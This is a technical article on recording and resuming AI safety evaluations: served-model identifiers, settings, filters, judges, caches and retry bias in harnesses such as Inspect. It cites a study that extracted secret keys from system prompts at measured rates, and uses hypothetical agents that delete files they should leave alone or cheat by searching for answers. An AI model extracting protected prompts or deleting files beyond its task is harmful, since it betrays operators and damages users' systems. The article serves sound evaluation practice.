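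Snapshots of one model can differ sharply in safety tests. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) put a secret key in each model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63 per cent of the time against `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` and 16.11 per cent against `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The two later GPT-4o snapshots revealed the key only about once or twice in 1,000 attempts, so the test showed no real difference between them.

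For downloaded weights, the record needs the revision hash, the quantization and the source of the files, because copies with the same model name and bit width can behave differently. A 4-bit version of CodeLlama 7B from Ollama revealed the key in 15.49 per cent of attempts, while a 4-bit version from TheBloke, another distributor of compressed models, revealed it in 58.16 per cent. The unquantized versions from the same two sources differed by about one percentage point.

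A model's test scores can depend on which host runs it, even when every host serves the same published weights. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found that scores depended on the host for every model. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty answers or cut them off below the advertised length. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers in this comparison, which it normally avoids in its published results, so part of each gap reflects failed requests. It also found that hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, so safety teams that test a model in its first week are especially likely to encounter these faults.

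The record of the access route should include any service that forwards the request. When requests for one model came through OpenRouter, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A record that gave only the requested effort would have been wrong for two of the three. The programming interface can also affect results. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most harnesses use.

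The record should contain the time of each call, so that a reader can compare the answers with faults that a provider discloses later, such as the misrouting of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025. A start time for the whole run is not enough, because a change can occur partway through a long run. The order of the requests is not enough either. In five of Facchini's October runs, the repetition numbers record the order but not the time between requests.

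The record should contain the full text of the system prompt or a hash of a file where it is saved. If the experiment sent no system prompt, "none sent" is more accurate than "none", since the provider may add its own. The harness should also save the number of billed input tokens, which can reveal a long hidden prefix.

The record should also list the settings used for each model, including defaults, because the default temperature varies between programs. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Facchini could not use the same settings for every model, so a single temperature reported for the whole study would have been incorrect for some of them. The temperature was 0.7 where the provider accepted it, but Claude Fable 5.1 did not accept a temperature and ran at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with no reasoning, while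 the Gemini models used a default amount of thinking that Facchini could not switch off.

Such settings do not always affect the score. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, its average score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but none of the differences was statistically significant because the benchmark has so few questions. If the settings are recorded, a later reader can check whether they explain a difference in scores.

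The filter field should distinguish an ordinary answer, a reported block, an answer from a fallback model, and a response that gives no information about filtering. It should also record any special access the account has. Without this field, a reader could not use the labels to calculate the three refusal rates in the earlier Fable 5 example.

The record should also describe the agent's scaffold, the software that gives the agent tools and instructions and returns the results of its actions. According to Epoch AI, a change of scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Readers cannot correct for the scaffold with a fixed adjustment, because the same change can help one model and hurt another. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on a test that asks agents to reproduce research results,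 and found that moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the accuracy of one Claude Opus version and lowered that of another. In a safety test, the tools also determine what misbehaviour is possible; for example, an agent without internet access cannot cheat by searching for the answers.

Harness versions matter for simpler tests too. Batzner and colleagues cite two scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different harnesses. They also reran parts of HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. On one task, the official run and the rerun selected different examples from the same dataset because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. A hash of the final items, in the order the harness sent them, would have differed between the two runs, even though the dataset's name and the recipe for selecting examples were the same.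 The record should also list the items that ran. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties.

Raw output lets a researcher fix scoring mistakes without calling the model again. In Facchini's audit, 251 responses did not follow the required format, and Facchini recovered all of them by using a fixed rule to find the last valid decision in the text. Discarding them would have biased one model's result, because the badly formatted answers clustered in certain hours and among certain kinds of founder. In the HELM reruns, the saved outputs showed that some official scores of zero came from empty answers. Empty answers are even more misleading in a refusal test, where a careless scorer could count them as safe behaviour.

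Retries can also change the result. Suppose a filter blocks a request half the time, independently on each attempt, and the harness retries up to three times and keeps the first answer. The filter blocks all four attempts only one time in 16, so it appears to block the request about 6 per cent of the time instead of 50. The record should therefore include every attempt with its error code, and the harness should retry network errors but not safety blocks.

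Inspect already stores much of this. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect records the provider's request and response IDs, with some exceptions for batch jobs. By default, though, it saves the raw exchange with the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The option `--log-model-api` saves every exchange. The extra storage is usually worth paying for when a hosted model may become unavailable within a year.

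### Judges, simulated users and opponents

For a judge model, the record should contain every field in the table, plus the judging prompt, the scoring rubric and the full text of each verdict. Otherwise a change of judge can look like a change in the model under test.

Evertz and colleagues showed how large this effect can be when they repeated an earlier study that used "GPT-4" to detect hateful posts. Of the three models that could plausibly fit that name, `gpt-4-0613` found 82 per cent of the hateful posts, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` found 62 per cent and `gpt-4-0125-preview` found 41 per cent. `gpt-4-0125-preview` was the strictest about what counts as hate, and the posts it flagged were the most likely to be hateful. In one case, `gpt-4-0613` labelled an insult aimed at unvaccinated people as identity hate, while `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` labelled it only as toxic. If judges of a model's harmful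 answers differed this much, replacing one with another could halve the measured rate of harm without any change in the model under test.

People sometimes correct a judge's labels after the run. Inspect keeps the original score along with each edit, its author and the reason, so a later reader can recompute the result with or without the corrections. The record should also include any labels that people assigned independently to check the judge, because those labels are the only direct evidence of how often the judge was wrong.

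Some experiments use another model to play a user or an opponent. In tau-bench, one model plays the customer and the model under test plays the agent. When Epoch AI compared hosts on this benchmark, each host served GLM-4.6 in both roles, so a low score could come from problems serving either the customer or the agent. Similarly, if an opponent's own safeguards make it refuse to write some attacks, the target will look more secure than it is. For both simulated users and opponents, the record should include the model's identifier, settings, filter status and raw output for every turn.

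### An example record

The following invented record covers one of the 500 harmful requests in a refusal test. Its hashes and identification codes are shortened, but a real record would give them in full.

```yaml
run_id: refusals-2026-11-17-a
item: poison-017
input: items.jsonl, line 17
epoch: 2 of 5
dataset_sha256: 4be1...c07a   # all 500 items, in the order sent
harness: refusal-harness 2.3.0, commit 7be41d0
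task_version: 1.4
scaffold: none

target:
  requested_model: gpt-5.6
  served_model: gpt-5.6-sol
  provider: OpenAI
  route: Responses API, no intermediary, standard account
  sent: 2026-11-17T14:03:22Z
  received: 2026-11-17T14:03:25Z
  request_id: req_81f...
  response_id: resp_5c2...
  system_prompt: none sent
  temperature: not sent
  top_p: not sent
  reasoning_effort: none
  max_output_tokens: 2048
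  tools: none
  filter_status: no block or fallback reported
  input_tokens: 38
  output_tokens: 19
  stop_reason: completed
  raw_output: "I can't help with that. If someone may have
    swallowed poison, call the emergency services now."
  attempts:
    - 14:03:07Z, HTTP 429 (rate limit), no output
    - 14:03:22Z, HTTP 200 (success)
  weights_hash: NOT DISCLOSED
  provider_system_prompt: NOT DISCLOSED
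  filter_version: NOT DISCLOSED
  serving_software: NOT DISCLOSED
  hardware_and_precision: NOT DISCLOSED
  batch_size: NOT DISCLOSED

judge:
  requested_model: claude-sonnet-4-6
  served_model: claude-sonnet-4-6
  provider: Anthropic
  route: Messages API, no intermediary, standard account
  sent: 2026-11-17T14:05:40Z
  received: 2026-11-17T14:05:42Z
  request_id: req_c09...
  response_id: msg_37a...
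  system_prompt: none sent
  judging_prompt_sha256: a97d...12fe   # includes the rubric
  temperature: 0
  reasoning: off
  max_output_tokens: 50
  tools: none
  filter_status: no block or fallback reported
  raw_output: "REFUSAL"
  attempts:
    - 14:05:40Z, HTTP 200 (success)
  not_disclosed: same six fields as for the target

simulated_user: not used
opponent: not used
score: refusal
score_edits: none
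```

The record should include the six undisclosed fields, even though they are empty, so that readers know the researcher looked for this information and could not find it, rather than forgot to look. The missing information also limits what the record can establish. It is good evidence that the service returned a refusal at 14:03 on 17 November, but weaker evidence that the model itself, and not an unreported filter, produced the refusal.

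### What published studies leave out

Few studies come close to this standard. In a study by Evertz and colleagues, 15 researchers reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. They found "model ambiguity", meaning too little detail to identify the model precisely, throughout 53 of the papers and in part of another nine. None of those papers discussed the problem, although some studied the safety of language models themselves.

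Results that researchers share publicly have similar gaps. By May 2026 Batzner and colleagues had gathered more than 200,000 results, and 98 per cent did not identify the provider or other platform that ran the model. Most of these results came from a single source that collects figures from papers, so the percentage partly reflects how that source records them. Even when the researchers gave each of 31 reporting formats equal weight, only 27 per cent of results identified the platform and 23 per cent included the temperature. Model names are also inconsistent, and a list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604.

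Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published experiments. They began with 85 articles from the 2024 editions of ICSE and ASE, two leading software-engineering conferences. Thirty-five articles came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to use. Eight identified the model simply as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and only 29 gave the temperature.

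The team tried to reproduce the 18 studies that used OpenAI models and appeared to have complete materials. Only five could be run, and of those, two were partly reproducible and none fully. The table lists the obstacles across all 18 attempts, and some studies had more than one.

| Obstacle | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| Missing code or data | 6 |
| Unstated or conflicting versions of supporting software | 6 |
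| General faults in the code | 5 |
| Withdrawn models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Programs that did not run | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors | 2 |
| Withdrawn external service | 1 |

Withdrawn models are the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. A perfect record of which model was used would therefore not have made most of these studies reproducible, because they also needed working code and a list of software versions. The numbers are for software-engineering research, but safety experiments depend on the same kinds of program.

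Missing model versions made the failed reproductions hard to interpret. One study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 per cent of a set of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues never got above 56 per cent in 15 runs. The study gave no snapshot, so they used `gpt-4-0613`, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from that choice. Another study's paper specified the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and the team ran `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`. The team's different results are weak evidence against the original ones because they came from another snapshot.

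The repeated runs also show why a record should cover several epochs. In a study of how well GPT-3.5 finds security flaws in code, the precision of one setup (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50 to 82 per cent over 30 runs. The published figure of 75.2 per cent falls within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any figure likely to be published would too.

Angermeir and colleagues found no sign that studies with a fixed model version were easier to reproduce, but five studies are far too few to detect such a link. The classification of one study is also doubtful, because the paper's summary table lists it as having a fixed version while the text states that its researchers gave none.

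About half of the articles with a conference badge for reusable materials failed to meet the badge's requirements a year later. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also found that badges do not consistently guarantee that the code still runs, and that weak version records persist despite modest recent progress.

### What reporting standards require

Guidance from several organisations could improve these records, but it varies in what information about the model it calls for. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to specify "the model or system configurations being tested", a phrase that leaves them to decide which details to give.

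The Every Eval Ever format, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, turns such advice into fields that software can check. A valid record must identify the model, the source of the result, the evaluation software and the time the record was created. The provider, the generation settings, the individual answers and the time of the evaluation are optional. A valid record can therefore show when a contributor copied a score from a paper but not when anyone tested the model.

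Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements low so that the collection could include older, incomplete results. That is sensible for an archive, but a team running a new experiment should treat the optional fields as compulsory. The format has a place for the judge model and its prompt, and it can link to a file of individual answers with a checksum that reveals later alterations. It has one main model identifier, so a team that wants to record both the requested and the served model name should put one of them in the additional details field.

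Government guidance focuses more on how to run a test. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, built on the draft that July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. It also tells them to document any change they make to the protocol as they go, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

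The network's guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do, so it leaves out much safety research. It excludes refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves agents to other documents, though it states that many of its practices apply to them. A team that counts refusals or cheating can use the advice on documentation, but has to add its own fields for filters, fallback models and tools.

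Developers' own reports need a different standard, because outsiders often cannot rerun the tests behind them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with examples of excellent reporting. It aims to give third parties enough information to judge a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, which predate the standard. Judging a test's quality takes less information than repeating the test, so a report could include enough for the first and still leave out the prompts and raw answers needed for the second.

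Some of those details are dangerous to publish. Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should withhold information that could enable misuse, which would often include a full log of successful attacks. A team can still publish the model identifiers, settings, times and error counts, together with a hash of the withheld log. A trusted reviewer who later receives the log can recompute the hash to confirm that the log has not changed since publication.

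## Storing results by model and resuming interrupted runs

Even with a full record of every request, a harness can combine answers from two models and report them as one model's results, usually because a run was interrupted. In a hypothetical example, a team starts a run of 1,000 harmful prompts using an alias that points to release A. The run stops after 600 prompts because the account has reached its spending limit. Before the team resumes the run, the provider points the alias to release B, which answers the remaining 400.

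| Answers stored under the alias | Prompts | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From release A | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| From release B | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 64 | 6.4% |

The harness reports that 6.4 per cent of the answers were unsafe, but neither release has that rate. The figure is an average of the two releases' rates, weighted by the share of prompts each answered (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10). If the run had stopped after 200 prompts and both releases had kept the same rates, the harness would have reported 8.8 per cent. Reproducing the result therefore requires interrupting the run at the same point.

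The team can separate the two parts if the harness saved the served-model string with each answer. A fair comparison also depends on the order of the prompts. The gap of six percentage points is about three and a half times its standard error, so if the order was random, the two releases very probably differ. But many datasets group prompts by topic. If the first 600 are about fraud and the last 400 about weapons, release A might also have given unsafe answers to 10 per cent of the weapons prompts. The gap could then come entirely from the topics, and the 4 per cent would apply only to release A's answers about fraud.

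### The result key

When a harness resumes a run, it has to decide which stored results still count. It does this by comparing a set of fields called the result key:

*k* = (model, task, settings, sample, epoch)

The harness may reuse a stored result only if all five fields of its key match those of the request it is about to send. This is safe only if requests with the same key have the same chance of producing any given score, so the key should include every field that could affect those chances.

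A team that is unsure whether a field belongs in the key should include it. If a necessary field is missing, the harness mixes results that should stay separate, and the error is not visible in the final score. An unnecessary field makes the harness repeat work it could have reused, which costs money but does not make the score wrong.

The key includes the epoch because repeated answers to one prompt are separate measurements. Without it, a harness that had finished the first of five epochs would reuse those answers for the other four, and the model would seem to have no run-to-run variation.

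| Change before resuming | What to do with finished results |
|---|---|
| Snapshot, host or access route | Start a new set of results |
| System prompt, tools or scaffold | Start a new set of results |
| Temperature, reasoning effort or answer length | Start a new set of results |
| Limit on an agent's messages, tokens or time | Start a new set of results |
| Fallback model after a safety block | Start a new set of results |
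| Harness version | Start a new set, unless the release notes rule out an effect |
| Wording of one prompt | Rerun that sample |
| Judge model or rubric | Keep the answers and score them all again |
| Number of simultaneous connections | Keep them, with the exception below |
| Log location or screen display | Keep them |

Connection limits usually affect only the speed of a run, but they can change the result if each sample has a wall-clock time limit. When a harness runs 100 agents at once instead of ten, each may wait longer for the model and run out of time earlier in its task. Long answers take longest to arrive, so a team that shortens the request timeout before resuming will lose more of them in the second part of the run.

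The judge has a separate row because the model's answer stays valid when the judge changes. The simplest approach is to keep two keys, one for answers and one for scores. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes how Airbnb stores judge scores under a key made up of the sample, the model's output, the judge's configuration and the metric. The key uses the text of the output instead of the model's name, so two models that give the same answer get the same verdict. Any difference between the models' scores then comes from samples they answered differently.

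The task field needs a version number that changes whenever old and new scores stop being comparable. Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 tests for UK AISI's harness, uses numbers such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* explains that the number rises when a change may affect comparability, and the letter changes when a change affects only how the task is called. Results from 3-A therefore remain valid under 3-B, as Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* confirms, but may not remain valid under 4-B.

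Updates to the harness are easy to overlook. According to its changelog, Inspect marked some correct multiple-choice answers as wrong before a release of 16 September 2026 because the model had put the letter in bold. A release of 9 October changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baselines may shift on a rerun. A team that updated Inspect halfway through a run could have prompted or scored the two halves differently, even if the model had stayed the same.

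### A resumption procedure

The procedure below prevents the failure in the opening example. The `start` function runs once, and `run` handles the first launch and every resumption.

```
start(alias, config, items):
    reply    = send(alias, "Reply with the word ready.")
    snapshot = reply.served_model
    if snapshot is missing:
        stop("cannot tell which model answered")
    manifest = {
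        requested: alias,
        model:     snapshot,
        allowed:   [snapshot],   # add any permitted fallback model
        config:    config,       # prompts, tools, settings, limits,
                                 # judge, task and harness versions
        items:     hash(items)
    }
    store = new_directory(snapshot + "-" + hash(manifest))
    write_once(store, manifest)
    return store

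run(store, config, items, epochs):
    m = read_manifest(store)
    if config != m.config or hash(items) != m.items:
        stop("the configuration has changed")
    for item in items:
        for epoch in 1..epochs:
            key = (m.model, m.config, item.id, epoch)
            if store.has_finished(key):
                continue
            reply = send(m.model, item, m.config)
            if reply.served_model not in m.allowed:
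                set_aside(store, key, reply)
                stop("another model answered")
            store.save_once(key, reply)
```

The harness resolves the alias once and then requests the snapshot by its own name. In the example, release A would have answered the last 400 prompts too, as long as the provider still offered it. If the provider had withdrawn release A, the 601st request would have returned an error. If the provider had redirected release A's name to release B, the check on the served-model string would have stopped the run at the 601st answer. A harness that sends 20 requests at once might waste all 20, but none of those answers would enter the results.

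The check works only if the provider returns an accurate name. Some services omit the name, and Inspect's changelog records a September 2026 fix for requests that had been failing for that reason. A team that uses such a service should write "unknown" in the record and rely on probe sets, which it also needs to detect version drift under an unchanged name. Some hosts return a name in a form that they don't accept in requests, so the harness has to keep sending the original identifier while comparing every reply with the name it received at the start.

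The team should decide before a run whether to permit fallbacks. If Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request to Fable 5, for instance, the served-model string will differ from the requested model for a legitimate reason. If the experiment is about the whole service, the team should put the fallback model on the allowed list and have the harness store its name with each answer it gave. If the experiment is about one model, the team should turn the fallback off. UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*, a reference page for one of Inspect's commands, lists the option `--fallback-models`, which controls fallbacks for Claude.

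The same check should cover the judge. If a different judge model responds, the harness should stop scoring but can keep collecting answers, because the team can score them later.

### Evaluation sets in Inspect

Inspect follows much of this procedure. The user passes the tasks, models and a log directory to one command, `inspect eval-set`. According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, Inspect tracks finished work within that directory, so each evaluation set should have its own. If the run stops, the user repeats the same command and Inspect schedules only the missing work. It also retries failed tasks automatically, up to ten times by default. The command fails if the directory contains files from outside the set, which helps prevent mixing two experiments. The user can override this check with `--log-dir-allow-dirty`.

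Other tools put more information in the directory. The harness from Prime Intellect, an AI company, names each output folder after the test environment, the model and the harness, and keeps a separate log for each launch attempt. Meridian Labs' *Running Flows* says that Inspect Flow, a companion package to Inspect, saves the full configuration, the evaluation set's identifier and the exact version of every installed package. A later reader could use the package list to discover that somebody updated the harness partway through.

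To match a task to an earlier log, Inspect computes an identifier, a hash of the task's configuration. Meridian Labs' *Flow Store* gives the fields:

| In the identifier | Left out |
|---|---|
| Task name and arguments | Number of samples to run |
| Model | Order of the samples |
| Solver (the steps or agent that produce an answer) and scorer | Retry settings |
| Temperature, top-p, maximum tokens, seed and similar settings | Number of parallel requests |
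| Limits on messages, tokens, running time and working time | |
| Sandbox and tool-approval settings | |

The served-model string is not on the list. The list may be incomplete, since Meridian Labs introduces it with the word "including", but Inspect needs the identifier before it sends any new request, and the served-model string arrives only with the answer. Inspect could compare the string in the old log with the one in the first new answer, but UK AISI's documentation of retries and evaluation sets describes no such comparison. If the user names an alias, the identifier will be the same before and after the alias moves to another release. On this evidence, Inspect would have kept the 600 answers from release A in the opening example and sent the other 400 prompts to release B.

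Inspect has the information needed for the check. Since 6 October 2026, it has used the name of the model that served each request to calculate the cost. Teams can therefore add the check themselves, or avoid most of the problem by giving Inspect a snapshot's name instead of an alias.

The risk is greater with the Flow Store, an index that lets Inspect Flow reuse logs from other directories and other members of a team. Inspect Flow copies the matching log with the most finished samples so that Inspect can run the rest. In an example from Meridian Labs, an earlier run finished 80 of 100 samples with `openai/gpt-4o` and a later run adds the remaining 20. That name is an alias, so the two sets of samples could come from different snapshots, and the documentation gives no limit on the age of the earlier log. Reuse across directories is off by default. A team that turns it on can write a filter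 that accepts only certain logs, such as those that name a snapshot.

A user can also extend a finished set. UK AISI's example adds GPT-6 Sol to a set that already contains GPT-6 Luna and an older Claude model, and raises the number of epochs from one to three. Adding a model is safe because its name is part of the identifier and its answers go into a separate log. Adding epochs is riskier for the models already in the set, because if a month has passed since the first epoch, differences between epochs may reflect version drift as well as run-to-run variation. An image test of GPT-6 Luna with one epoch before OpenAI's September 2026 repair and two after it would have mixed results from two configurations.

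Even separate logs can contain answers or scores from the wrong model if the harness has a fault. Inspect's changelog for 6 October 2026 describes a fix to its Hugging Face support. When requests for different models ran at the same time, Inspect had used the first request's model and settings for the others. A week earlier, Inspect fixed some built-in scorers that could use the wrong judge when a user tested several models on one task. Teams that ran several models together on older versions should check whether these faults affected their results.

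Inspect has a second command, `inspect eval-retry`, which resumes from a particular log file. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that it writes a new log, copies the finished samples into it and keeps the original task ID. It also takes the model endpoint, the sandbox and other settings from the old log, so the user has less chance to change something by accident. The options in UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* cover connection limits, timeouts and error thresholds, but include none for a different model, temperature or system message. (A retry also runs code that the log names, so nobody should use the command on a stranger's log without reading it first.)

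### Sample IDs and shuffled datasets

A harness that skips finished samples must be able to identify them. If the dataset has no IDs, Inspect numbers the samples in order, which works only while the order stays the same. If the team in the opening example had shuffled its 1,000 prompts at each launch, Inspect would have treated samples 1 to 600 as finished after the restart and run only samples 601 to 1,000. About 240 of those 400 would have been prompts that the model had already answered. The final log would have contained 1,000 results but only about 760 different prompts, and about 240 prompts would never have been run.

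Inspect can detect a shuffled dataset only if the shuffle used Inspect's own `dataset.shuffle()` function, in which case it logs a warning and reuses no earlier results. UK AISI therefore recommends giving every sample an explicit ID, so that the order doesn't matter.

Explicit IDs create a smaller problem, which is that Inspect may reuse an old result after somebody edits the prompt. Since 25 September 2026, Inspect has reused old results when a dataset grows, provided that the new dataset contains all the old samples and the IDs are stable. If the dataset shrinks, Inspect runs everything again. It is unclear from the changelog whether Inspect detects new wording under an old ID. A team can avoid the problem by using a hash of the prompt's text as the sample's ID, so that any edit produces a new ID and a new result.

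### Crashes and half-finished agent episodes

If an ordinary error stops a run, such as a fault in the scorer, Inspect writes a log with all the finished samples. If a power failure or other crash stops it, the log lacks any finished samples that Inspect had not yet written to it. Inspect normally writes samples to the log in groups of ten and keeps them in a separate database on disk until then. Both `inspect eval-set` and `inspect eval-retry` recover samples from this database automatically.

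Inspect keeps the database for three days after the process ends. If a team resumes a crashed run later than that, Inspect can reuse only what it had already written to the log. A crash can also lose more work when many samples are in progress. If a harness sends all 100 prompts of a small test at once and crashes a minute later, it may have finished very few of them.

An agent episode can take hours, so restarting every unfinished episode can waste a lot of time. Inspect's `--checkpoint` option saves the state of each running sample, by default after every 500,000 tokens. Users can also set an interval in minutes or turns. To resume from a saved state, they have to pass the same `--checkpoint` value again, or Inspect will not find the files.

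When Inspect resumes a run from a saved state, it restores the conversation and the parts of the sandbox that it captured, but not changes outside the sandbox, such as a message the agent sent to a test server. A faulty restoration can also give the agent information it should not have. Until a fix in September 2026, resuming could leave behind files newer than the saved state, so an agent might have found the results of work that, according to its restored conversation, it had not yet done. For a safety test, it is often better to restart the episode in a fresh environment, unless that would cost too much.

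If the model changes between saving an episode and resuming it, the team needs to restart the episode. If release A planned an attack and release B declined to carry it out, the team can't attribute the result to either release, though it could still split a run of 1,000 separate prompts by release. The harness should check the served-model string at every turn and discard any episode in which it changes.

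Some episodes never finish. UK AISI describes a loop in which a few agents hang, the user kills the process, and the retry runs the same episodes until they hang again. With `--incomplete-action error`, Inspect marks the episodes in progress as terminated and, if nothing else is missing, gives the log the status "success". The `--incomplete-max` option limits how many episodes Inspect may close this way, so that a provider's outage does not end a mostly unfinished run. A reader can easily miss that some episodes in a "success" log have no ordinary result, so a report should state how many there were and why they hung, especially if the agent caused it, for example by starting a network scan that never ends.

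### Duplicate rows

A harness can also store one result twice. It may save an answer, lose the connection before it receives confirmation, and then send the same prompt again. Duplicates distort a score when some kinds of answer are duplicated more often than others. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and that these are more likely to time out because they are longer. If the harness stores 20 of the unsafe answers twice, it will report 60 unsafe answers out of 1,020, or 5.9 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

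The remedy is to allow one result per key and decide in advance which attempt counts. The first finished attempt is a good choice because nobody can then replace an answer they dislike. Braintrust's *retry safe eval workers with stable row ids* describes a different system, in which a retry with the same row ID creates a new version of the row and the interface displays the latest one. The old version's detailed records stay attached until the user deletes them, so a team that counts an agent's tool calls from those records could include calls from an abandoned attempt. Braintrust's simpler alternative is to create a new experiment for each attempt and treat the one that succeeds as the official result.

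Comet, another maker of evaluation software, has a function that resumes an experiment by its ID. Comet's *Resume an interrupted evaluation* explains that this function keeps the finished runs and repeats only the others. It reads the dataset from the stored experiment, but the user must again supply the function that calls the model. If somebody has changed the model's name in that function since the first launch, the resumed part will use the new model. Inspect's retry command is safer here because it takes the model from the log.

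### Batch jobs and caches

Many providers accept batch jobs, in which a harness submits many requests together and collects the answers later. The harness cannot stop at the first answer from the wrong model, because the provider may have processed the whole batch by then, but it can still check each served-model string before saving the answer. Smaller batches limit the loss if the model changes. The harness should save the batch's ID on submission so that after a crash it can collect the answers instead of paying for them again and creating duplicates. It should also label each request with its sample ID and epoch, since answers may come back in a different order.

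A cache is a store of earlier answers that a harness checks before it sends a request. Inspect's `--cache` option keeps answers for seven days unless the user sets another period. This saves money when a researcher is correcting a scorer and runs the same prompts many times. It is unsuitable for measuring change, because if a team repeats a test after five days to see whether the model has drifted, the cache may return the old answers and the model will appear unchanged.

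Cache expiry can also mix results from different releases. Until late October 2026, a bug in Inspect made some caches expire after a week even though users had set them never to expire. A run resumed eight days after it stopped could therefore have sent new requests instead of using stored answers. If the run used a model alias, some of those requests might have reached a different model.

Airbnb built its cache to reduce noise in its evaluations. Saberidokht reports that about three-quarters of the reference answers generated by the company's language models changed between labelling runs on identical inputs. A judge's scores drifted by about one per cent between runs on the same data, while the improvements the team was looking for were often only one to three per cent. More than half of the outputs from competing models were identical strings. Because Airbnb stored references and verdicts,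 it did not have to regenerate them, and a job that failed at example 8,000 could resume from there.

Saberidokht describes the resulting evaluation as deterministic, but determinism doesn't make it more accurate. If a judge labels a borderline answer "unsafe" three times in ten, the cache keeps whichever label came first, and every later run reuses that label even if it is wrong. A safety team can use such a cache to compare two releases under the same verdicts, but the team should separately measure how much the judge's labels vary, using a sample of answers with the cache turned off.

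### Bias from rerunning failed samples

Rerunning only the failures from a run is harmless if they have nothing to do with the model's behaviour, as when a provider limits the rate of requests. In other cases, UK AISI warns, it can bias the results. If a fault in the agent occurs only with certain inputs, those inputs get extra attempts and so more chances to succeed.

In safety tests, the behaviour under study may itself cause an episode to fail. Suppose that in each of 1,000 episodes an agent has a 10 per cent chance of deleting files it should leave alone. Half of the deletions also destroy something the test environment needs, and the episode ends in an error. On the first pass, the harness scores 900 safe episodes and 50 deletions, and 50 episodes fail. If it reruns the failures until all of them finish, nearly all will be scored as safe, and the final deletion rate will be about 5.3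 per cent. Leaving the failures out gives the same figure (50 of 950), which is little more than half the true rate.

UK AISI recommends checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the others. That would reveal a fault tied to particular inputs, but it would find no difference here. Every episode has the same risk, so the retried episodes that finish also contain deletions 5.3 per cent of the time. The evidence is in the failed attempts. Inspect keeps the original errors of a retried sample in a field called `error_retries`, and somebody should read a selection of them before accepting the score.

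With the `score_on_error` option, Inspect scores a failed sample from the state it reached, if the scorer can handle an incomplete episode. Otherwise, the team can report a range. In the example, the rate is 5 per cent if none of the 50 failed samples involved a deletion and 10 per cent if all of them did.

Refusals can be lost if a harness treats a provider's safety block as an error. Inspect's `--fail-on-refusal` option, which is off by default, turns these blocks into errors. Inspect does not normally score failed samples, so a refusal study with the option on would lose some of the refusals it was meant to count. Some older versions had this problem even with the option off. Until 1 October 2026, samples failed when OpenAI's service blocked a request over biological risk, and a similar problem affected some refusals by xAI's Grok until 25 September. A team that studied biological misuse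 with an older version should check its errors for blocked requests.

### When the model disappears mid-run

A provider may retire a model before a run is complete. The team can then report the partial results or run the whole test on the successor. Sending only the remaining prompts to the successor would save money, but the score would combine results from two models and be as meaningless as the earlier 6.4 per cent.

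A partial result is often still useful. With 24 unsafe answers to 600 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for release A's rate is 2.7 to 5.9 per cent. If release A had answered all 1,000 prompts at the same rate, the interval would have been 3.0 to 5.4 per cent, so the interruption reduced precision only slightly. These intervals are valid only if the 600 prompts are a random selection, so it is worth shuffling the dataset once before the first launch, with explicit IDs and a recorded seed. If the prompts were in order of topic, the report should list the topics that release A completed and make no claim about the rest.

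Partial results from agents have a further bias, because short episodes finish first. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has software that lets users cap spending on a whole evaluation set. According to METR's *Eval Set Config Reference*, when spending reaches the cap, the software cancels unfinished work without scoring it and keeps the completed results. The unfinished samples can resume later under a higher cap. If the model becomes unavailable in the meantime, the completed results will contain too many short episodes, and agents may behave differently in long ones. A team can reduce this bias by reporting only the episodes that started before the earliest unfinished one.

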